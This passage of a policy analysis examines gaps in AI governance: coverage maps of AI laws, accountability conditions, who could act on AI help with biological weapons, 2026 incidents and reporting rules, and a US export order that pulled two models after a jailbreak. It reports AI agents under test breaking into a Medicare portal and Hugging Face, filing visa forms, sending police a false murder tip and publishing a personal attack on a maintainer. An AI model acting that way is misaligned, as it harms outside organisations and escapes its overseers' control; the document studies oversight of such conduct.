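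By March 2026, Congress and agencies had fully carried out 72% of the 2,148 proposals in this series and partly carried out another 6%. The total excludes 165 proposals that GAO dropped because circumstances had changed, and including them would lower the 72% to 66%. Many of the proposals concern savings or tax collection and are unrelated to coordination, so these percentages do not measure how often agencies fix a confused division of work.

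These audits rarely report that nobody is handling a risk. The 2010 law behind them requires GAO to look for programmes with duplicative goals, so GAO starts with a list of existing programmes and compares them. A task that nobody performs isn't on that list, and it has no budget to cut or staff to interview. GAO also measures much of its success by money saved, and filling a gap usually costs money.

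Even the list of existing programmes is hard to compile. Congress has required a full inventory since 2011, but in March 2026 GAO found that the White House budget office's inventory did not fully meet 13 of 20 legal requirements. The count also depends on the criteria used. GAO found 209 federal programmes for science and mathematics education in 13 agencies, while a government committee using different criteria found 252 in 11.

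GAO noticed the gap in boating equipment because it was studying a kind of hazard, unsafe consumer products, and asked eight agencies which parts of it they covered. An auditor could similarly list the dangers of AI, then look for a body with the duty, the information and the power to deal with each. Making the list would be the hard part, because if the auditor left out a danger, the audit would not reveal whether anyone was handling it.

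## What maps of AI governance show about uncovered risks

Researchers have begun to list the risks of AI. Most then collect laws and policies, record which of the listed risks each one covers, and count how many cover each risk. These counts show which risks officials write about, but not whether any governance body is responsible for addressing them.

### What a thousand documents mention

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* sorts more than 1,000 laws, standards and other texts by the risks they cover. The texts come from AGORA, an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the project team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code the rest. For each of 24 risks, a document scores 1 if it doesn't mention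 the risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, and 3 if it sets out explicit measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used these scores for 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. Some of the risks closest to a catastrophe received little attention:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with explicit measures |
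|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 38 | 10 |
| Several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |

The figures for weapons are uncertain because an appendix swaps the definitions of weapons and fraud. If the model followed the definitions rather than the labels, 160 documents mention weapons and 62 set out measures.

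Hung and colleagues also compared federal attention with each sector's vulnerability. In an earlier survey, 272 experts had rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on a risk that mention the sector. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams (a 5, which converts to 1), but only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance, so the gap is about 0.8. Across all the risks, finance had the largest gap of any sector.

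That gap would close only if every document about fraud mentioned finance. The researchers acknowledge that their formula produces a positive gap for most pairs of sector and risk, so they present the results as a ranking. The ranking also has a weakness, because AGORA leaves out most laws that don't mention AI, and finance has many such laws. The Bank of England, for instance, relies on rules that don't single out AI, and an American regulator that did the same would add nothing to the count.

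The count also includes bills that never became law, and it weights every document equally. For example, a section of a flood-forecasting act that lists AI as a possible topic for research fellowships at the National Weather Service counts as much as a major executive order.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the language model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a document uses the language of governance. The model also misapplied "governance failure", the category closest to an accountability gap, and the Initiative warned readers not to rely on that category's high ranking. Hung and colleagues, who used classifications from the same project, still list it as the second most mentioned risk. Because the model tends to overcount coverage, its low counts are more believable than its high ones, so the near absence of documents on interacting agents is probably real. But the cut-off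 date excludes the guidance on escaped agents that CISA, the NSA and NIST issued in October 2026.

### Detailed policies and the power to enforce them

In a 2026 comparison, one analyst scored 21 prominent laws, international declarations and company policies against 29 risks, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for an acknowledgement, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement, such as audits or penalties. The average score was 0.64. Companies' voluntary policies scored highest on frontier risks. Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act, and 2.3 on security and conflict, compared with 0.5 for the Act.

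Some of these figures conflict. The analyst reported that no company policy scored 3 on any risk, but a policy can't average 2.3 without scoring at least one 3. The pattern is still plausible, because companies already run the tests their policies describe and can write about them in detail. A company can rewrite its policy without asking anyone, and the four-part test of ownership excludes the company that creates the risk. The same policies scored close to zero on economic harm, which companies have less reason to write rules about.

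*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 international texts for ideas of what successful AI would be, so its results don't measure which risks the texts cover. The EU, OECD, G20, UNESCO, UN and Council of Europe published the texts between 2018 and 2025, and eight came from EU bodies. A legal researcher coded six by hand, and an algorithm grouped related words in all 13.

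Golpayegani and colleagues find that accountability was a core principle for the EU's expert group in 2018 but appears less in later EU texts, which focus more on enforcement and compliance. They also see remaining gaps in holding data providers and model developers accountable. But over the same period the EU gained a binding law and the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, so accountability probably increased even though the word appears less often.

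Other mapping tools sort documents by what they are for. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, a commentary from the Brookings Institution, describe three tools from a draft report called *Decoding AI Governance*:

- A "stack" arranges instruments by how abstract they are. It grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025.
- A "map" sorts them by theme, such as safety or transparency.
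- "Anchors and hooks" trace which texts build on which. For example, the G7's reporting framework can serve as an anchor for other instruments on managing risk, and it hooks onto the transparency rules of the EU AI Act.

These tools could help a company see that one report satisfies several frameworks, but none of them records who must act on a risk. Experts who discussed the draft in April 2026 nearly raised this objection when they said that a layer's intended function may differ from what it does in practice. They also wanted the tools to track changes in institutions' roles, as when a safety institute moves from studying future risks towards enforcement.

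### What 480 incidents reveal

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started from incidents instead of documents. They selected 480 incidents dated 2020 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then had 1,365 records. A program then searched the reports for keywords suggesting compliance with parts of the EU AI Act, the NIST risk management framework and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Words such as "recall" or "shutdown", for instance, counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system.

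In 77.1% of the incidents, the program found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes on sale. Companies had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of them, usually after the harm was public. It is misleading to call the first group non-compliant, as Mumtaz and colleagues do, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not apply when these incidents happened and the NIST framework is voluntary. The 77.1% figure is better read as a measure of how seldom public reports mention monitoring.

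The study flagged 47 incidents (9.8%) as non-compliant under two or more frameworks. Depending on the pair of frameworks compared, between 2.2% and 11.3% of the incidents flagged under either were flagged under both. Mumtaz and colleagues concluded that having several frameworks doesn't automatically provide a safety net.

Low overlap could also mean that the frameworks specialise, since a data-protection law and a product-safety law should catch different problems. The figure is even harder to interpret because the GDPR produced so few flags. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, but the reports contained so little information about data protection that the program could classify only 7.8% of those incidents. It flagged nine of the 219 (4.1%). The AI Act's monitoring rule produced about 370 flags. Even if these included all nine GDPR incidents, the overlap would be only 9/370, or 2.4%. A figure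 near 2% is therefore compatible with almost complete agreement about the incidents that the program could judge under the GDPR.

Companies detected only 24 of the study's 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of those 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. But much of this difference was built in, because the program counted the way an incident was detected as one of its signs of monitoring. The researchers warn about a different bias, which is that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general and may fix many problems before anyone hears of them.

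An incident database provides little evidence about catastrophes, because it records harms that have already happened. Mumtaz and colleagues also screened out malicious misuse, so their sample would not have included a case in which a chatbot helped someone with a weapon. They left checking the program's coding against expert judgement to future work.

### When no one can be held accountable

Even a governance body with wide powers needs someone to use them on. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems leave nobody for a forum to hold accountable, however hard it tries. They coded 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and sorted the results into 20 conditions under nine headings. One researcher coded all the interviews, and the team settled doubtful cases in meetings instead of measuring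 agreement between coders.

Several conditions are familiar from studies of government, such as responsibility spread across a chain of suppliers. Another is "nominal responsibility", in which someone is formally responsible for a system but has no authority over it, much like an institute that must test models but can't restrict them. Other conditions are specific to AI. For example, a court can't imprison software, and an agent may create further agents faster than anyone can trace them.

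Nguyen and colleagues then turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. One of its agents had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Even a regulator with all the necessary powers couldn't have ordered that person to do anything during that time. The team found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case.

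The claim that accountability is impossible "regardless of effort" is stronger than this example supports. The operator was hidden, but a law could require hosts of such agents to record who runs them. Nguyen and colleagues would answer that such a law changes the arrangement, and they accept that accountability may then become possible. On that reading, the framework is a useful list of things to change. It would be more convincing if the team had also applied the 20 questions to a case in which someone was held accountable, because the test would be of little use if most of its conditions were present in every case.

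### Who owns help with a biological weapon?

The four-part test of ownership gives a different kind of map. Suppose someone with basic scientific training asks a frontier model to help build a biological weapon, and the model gives useful advice. The matrix below shows who must watch for this and what each body can do about it. "Filled" means the named document gives a body that part of ownership, and "partly filled" means the document gives only some of it. An empty cell is certain if no reading of the document would fill it, and disputed if a lawyer could plausibly argue that an existing power applies.

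| | Duty to watch | Right to information | Power to act | Must answer for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Filled, though its force is disputed: the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models (AI Act, Articles 55 and 88) | Filled: documents and access to the model (Articles 91 and 92) | Filled: safeguards, restriction, recall and fines (Articles 93 and 101) | Filled: the European Parliament can remove the Commission (Treaty on European Union, Article 17) |
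| US, federal | Partly filled: CAISSI evaluates models for biological risks (NIST's list of its tasks) | Empty, disputed: CAISSI relies on voluntary agreements (same list) | Empty, disputed: the ban on biological weapons covers knowing conduct (18 U.S. Code, section 175) | Partly filled: committees of Congress oversee agencies (Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946) |
| US, California | Partly filled: the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports (SB 53) | Partly filled: incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments (SB 53) | Partly filled: the attorney general can seek fines (SB 53) | Partly filled: the office reports each year to the legislature and governor (SB 53) |
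| UK | Partly filled: the AI Security Institute tests for biological misuse (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023) | Empty, certain for the institute: it is not a regulator (same document) | Empty, disputed: the law bans the weapon and doesn't mention models (Biological Weapons Act 1974, section 1) | Filled: ministers account to Parliament for their departments (Ministerial Code) |
| International | Empty, certain: each state must prevent such weapons on its own territory (Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV) | Empty, certain: states promise to consult and to cooperate with investigations (Articles V and VI) | Empty, disputed: the Security Council can bind states (UN Charter, Article 25) | Empty, certain: the Council reports to the General Assembly, which can't overrule it (Article 24) |

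Only the EU has one body that comes close to passing the whole test. The AI Act's recitals name biological weapons among the systemic risks that providers must manage, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses to comply. The weakest point is the duty to watch, because the articles on supervision mostly set out what the Commission "may" do. A citizen might therefore struggle to show that the Commission had broken the law by never examining a particular model. If a model sold in Europe gave help with biological weapons and the Commission did nothing, it would probably have failed to use authority it already had.

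The Commission's responsibility also has a limit that a coverage map would miss. These articles apply to general-purpose models, so they don't cover a specialised program that only designs proteins or viruses, though such a program might be more dangerous in expert hands.

The U.S. federal cells are the hardest to fill in. Prosecutors can charge a person who builds a biological weapon, and they can ask a court for an injunction under section 177 of Title 18. To get an injunction against an AI developer, they would have to persuade a judge that keeping a model online is prohibited conduct, even though the developer never intended to help anyone make a weapon. It is also debatable whether emergency powers could fill the gap. If none of these powers applies, the failure in the United States would be a lack of authority, because CAISI can discover the danger but no federal body can make the developer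 remove it.

California's law counts expert-level help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk, but a developer has to report an incident of this kind only after harm has occurred. A developer can be fined for breaking the law's requirements on safety plans and reports or for ignoring its own published plan, but giving dangerous advice is not itself a violation.

In Britain, section 4 of the Biological Weapons Act 1974 lets police get a search warrant when they suspect someone of making a biological weapon, but it gives the AI Security Institute no right to examine an AI model beforehand. The minister responsible for the institute must still answer to Parliament, even though the institute has little power.

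The international row has the most empty cells, and most of them are certain to be empty. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate because governments abandoned talks on verification in 2001. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to stop private groups from acquiring biological weapons, and a committee checks what laws states have passed. Neither the convention nor the resolution gives anyone access to an AI model. The Council could in principle order states to act against a dangerous model, but any of its five permanent members could veto the order, and most of the leading developers are based in two of those countries.

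The coverage map and the matrix differ on how well the United States covers weapons risks. In the map, weapons are among the better-covered risks, with explicit measures in about 40% of the federal documents that mention them. In the matrix's weapons row, two of the four federal cells are empty and the other two are only partly filled. The map also omits the strongest law in that row, the federal ban on biological weapons, which doesn't mention AI.

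A would-be attacker can still face obstacles where a cell is empty, because the matrix covers only the moment when a model gives advice, and a weapon also requires materials, equipment and a place to work. American health and agriculture officials, for example, register and inspect laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. Those officials are responsible for a later part of the same risk, but they have no duty to find out what AI models can teach. None of the documents in the matrix requires anyone to tell them when a new model makes one of their safeguards easier to get around.

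## What happened to reports of AI incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test entered or misused the systems of several outside organisations, and the AI company often found out before the organisation did. How soon officials learned of an incident, and could act on it, depended first on the company and then on whoever in government read its message.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The site held no individual patient data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web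 portal*.

In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what each side knew:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public |
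| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking the claim, and their security chief warns other technology executives |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the weakness is real |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute now know |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI recorded the incident after about 54 days and first told someone in government 29 days later. The news then took another nine days to pass through government. The 54-day figure is a maximum, because OpenAI may have found the incident before 12 August.

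OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. But it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Services Australia confirmed the weakness a day after it began checking, though OpenAI's email had told the agency's staff where to look.

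Diffusion of responsibility among public bodies can explain very little of this delay. For the first 83 days no public body knew about the intrusion, so none could have assumed another would handle it. Services Australia might have noticed the intrusion itself, but missing it would be one agency's failure to monitor its own website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

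Services Australia then took five days to find the email and confirm the problem. Four more days passed before the prime minister's office and the central cyber and AI bodies heard about it. If confusion over who was in charge caused any delay, it was most likely in those four days, about 4% of the total. But staff may simply not have realised that an AI agent's involvement made the tip a matter for anyone else, since a weakness in a minor website looks like work for a technical team.

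The larger problem was that the government depended on OpenAI choosing to tell it about the incident. The federal auditor had recently found a similar weakness. In December 2025, iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that Services Australia had no legal power to make outside organisations share information about breaches affecting credentials it had issued. The auditor recommended arrangements for timely notice of breaches involving identifiers such as Medicare numbers. Those arrangements would not have covered the OpenAI incident, which exposed no such numbers.

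The same audit gives a reason to doubt that a reporting duty is enough. It found that Services Australia had itself taken 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of 165 data breaches, although the law gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach. Each of those delays was longer than the 29 days OpenAI took with no comparable deadline.

The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents, and the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, is helping with a forensic investigation. The taskforce will also consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether existing law is suitable for AI agents. Ministers plan dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. A duty to report within a few days of discovery could shorten the 29 days. It would not shorten the 54 days before discovery unless developers also had to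 check their test logs promptly. To shorten the nine days, the government would need to name an office to receive such reports and say whom it must tell.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, came to light much faster. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026). OpenAI announced this on 21 July, Android Authority reported. Hugging Face had noticed the attack itself, so the public didn't have to wait for OpenAI to search its logs.

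Private organisations carried out most of the published investigations. OpenAI and Hugging Face each issued an account, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent one on 26 August. According to *Agentic AI security*, an article by the software vendor Aptible, METR worked directly from about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Anthropic hired METR to investigate its models' intrusions during the Irregular tests, under an agreement that defined METR's access and set an initial term of eight weeks.

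Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the attack, so it is hard to name an American public body that had a right to hear about it from the company. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it refused to answer. If it refused after 12 August, it already had the Medicare incident on record. Individual members can't compel an answer, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September.

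A court might obtain more. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the attack, and OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. If the case proceeds, the plaintiff could demand internal documents, but they would arrive long after an agency could have used them to limit any damage.

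According to Fortune, the European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had formally reported another incident, in which the company's agents took over a German wiki. The Commission would not say when it had received the report, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had reported on time.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted forms on real websites during tests. The forms included 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the applications were submitted between May and August 2026. But *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), published on the conservative commentary site PJ Media, dates 19 of them to August 2025. If that date is right, about 14 months passed before the department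 heard about most of them.

Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it, and the police didn't know it existed until Anthropic told them, as Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) gives the dates, which allow a comparison with the other cases:

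| Incident | Who noticed it first | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | At most 5 days | OpenAI announced its role a day after finding it |
| Police tip | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | About a month or more | One to two weeks |

In the three cases that the developer found, discovery took longer than notification. Victims often can't make up for this delay by detecting incidents themselves. PBS reported that two of the three organisations affected in the Irregular tests told Anthropic they had not detected the activity.

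These four cases are a poor sample of AI incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records after the Hugging Face attack, so the run of disclosures in September and October doesn't show that incidents were becoming more common. An incident becomes public only if somebody looks for it, recognises it and discloses it, and undiscovered incidents may have lasted longer. Companies may also have reported other incidents quickly and in confidence. None of the four caused serious physical harm, so they are weak evidence of how officials would treat an emergency. Internal government correspondence is available only for the Medicare case, and the nine days that one government took to pass on a warning can't show whether others are faster.

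Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. The next day it told the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had created five days earlier, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). It also notified each of the other agencies involved, so one company review led to separate messages to federal, state and local offices.

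The task force replied that notifying the government and repairing the harm were "not optional". AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), citing Axios, described the reply as a White House mandate, but PJ Media noted that it named no penalty. On 17 October, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk.

### Where a company must report today

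As of December 2026, California's SB 53 imposes the main American reporting duty written specifically for frontier AI. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to.

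The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage,
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and
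- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The Medicare intrusion, the visa applications and the police tip would probably not qualify for reporting under California's law, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face attack fell under the last category, but would have to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. California could therefore fully enforce its law and still receive no report of most of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026.

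From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, so the two states' rules now differ mainly in who receives the reports and in New York's shorter deadline.

The EU has a wider duty, under Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Fortune reported that the article gives them 15 days, and two for the most severe incidents, but those deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The code allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.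 The Act's exemption for research before release could still lead to disputes about incidents during internal tests.

Federal reporting of AI incidents remains largely voluntary. Clayton called a timely and comprehensive reporting process a central priority. His task force has 120 days from 4 October, until 1 February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations. Those recommendations would not by themselves create a legal duty to report, but Congress could create one, as could an agency if an existing statute allowed it.

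### One incident, several reports

Suppose that at noon on Monday 11 January 2027, a large Californian developer discovers that an agent under test has entered a Belgian hospital's network and copied patient records. The agent runs on a model already on sale in Europe, which weakens any claim to the research exemption. The developer has signed the EU code and calls the hospital immediately.

The hospital then has duties of its own. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, it must report a significant incident to the national authority, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Under the GDPR, it has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach that puts people's privacy at risk. The reports due would depend on whether anyone was hurt:

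| Who reports, and to whom | If nobody is hurt | If the intrusion also injures a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to the EU AI Office | 16 January | 16 January |
| Developer to New York's new office | None | 14 January |
| Developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | None | 26 January |
| Hospital to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | 12 and 14 January | 12 and 14 January |
| Hospital to the Belgian Data Protection Authority | 14 January | 14 January |
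| Developer to the Super Intelligence Force | "Immediately", with no stated penalty | "Immediately", with no stated penalty |

If nobody is hurt, the developer is legally required to file one report, and the hospital must send three notices to two authorities. If someone is injured, the developer must file two more reports, to American states that have no authority over the hospital. If patients are still in danger, California's 24-hour rule also applies, and the developer must then work out which authority is appropriate for an emergency in Ghent or Antwerp.

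The hospital's deadlines all start when it learns of the breach, in this example from the developer's telephone call. None of the AI reporting rules in the table sets a firm deadline for that call. If the developer had waited 29 days, as OpenAI did before telling Services Australia, the two Belgian authorities might not have heard from the hospital until the middle of February. The AI Office would have had its report since 16 January, but the code gives it no deadline for passing the news to Belgium.

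## Who can order a frontier AI model stopped

A warning about a dangerous model is most useful when it reaches someone who can have the model switched off. The clearest American example of this power is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

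At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

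The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had produced only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it.

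Lutnick reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned the next day.

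What Anthropic did in return is known mainly from its own account. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. It promised the government

- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards before release,
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks,
- staff and computing power for joint research, and
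- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It is unclear whether Lutnick made any of them a condition. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) could not establish what the company had to do to satisfy him.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries,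 such as China and Russia. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Lawyers disagree most about whether using a model over the internet is an export. When a customer in Canada sends a question and receives an answer, the model stays on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power.

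Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The essay argues that there is no reason to treat access to a model more strictly.

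The second ground also fits the order poorly, because it concerns particular countries and the order covered every foreign national. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using such a fear to justify a worldwide requirement.

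Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the order had a plausible legal framework, since the model's weights are clearly technology and some of its answers might count as information needed to build cyber weapons. But neither argument easily supports a ban on all foreign use, because ordinary users never receive the weights and most answers have nothing to do with weapons.

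Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what standard he had applied, who had tested the model and who could decide to restore access. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

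In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. That answers the question for the second legal ground but does not clearly answer it for the first, which has its own procedure.

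No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Had the case continued, Legion would have had to argue that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual judicial review of agency action.

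### A fast response or an unaccountable one

The episode shows that a government can act quickly without a dedicated AI law. Three days after the release, one department took a widely used model off the market within hours, without waiting for any other agency. William Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons would not have predicted this. Other developers noticed, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

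But acting against Anthropic may have carried unusually little political risk. The administration had been in conflict with the company since February over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. In the terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the department had little to lose by acting, so the case is weak evidence of how fast it would move against a company with allies in the White House. A less political explanation is that officials may simply have believed Anthropic's own warning in April that its first Mythos model was too risky to distribute widely.

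The case for calling the order unaccountable is stronger. The department had published no threshold, so other developers couldn't tell what would prompt a similar letter. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not tell Anthropic why the restrictions were necessary. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of the testing centre, then called CAISI, in another part of the department. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's experts may not have shared the concern behind its order, but nobody outside has seen what they told Lutnick.

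Anthropic also sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, a separate dispute in which the government had to produce the record behind its decision. The judge called that record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Lutnick withdrew the export order before anyone could make him produce a comparable record. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the risk of another shutdown remained a concern for the company's plans to sell shares to the public.

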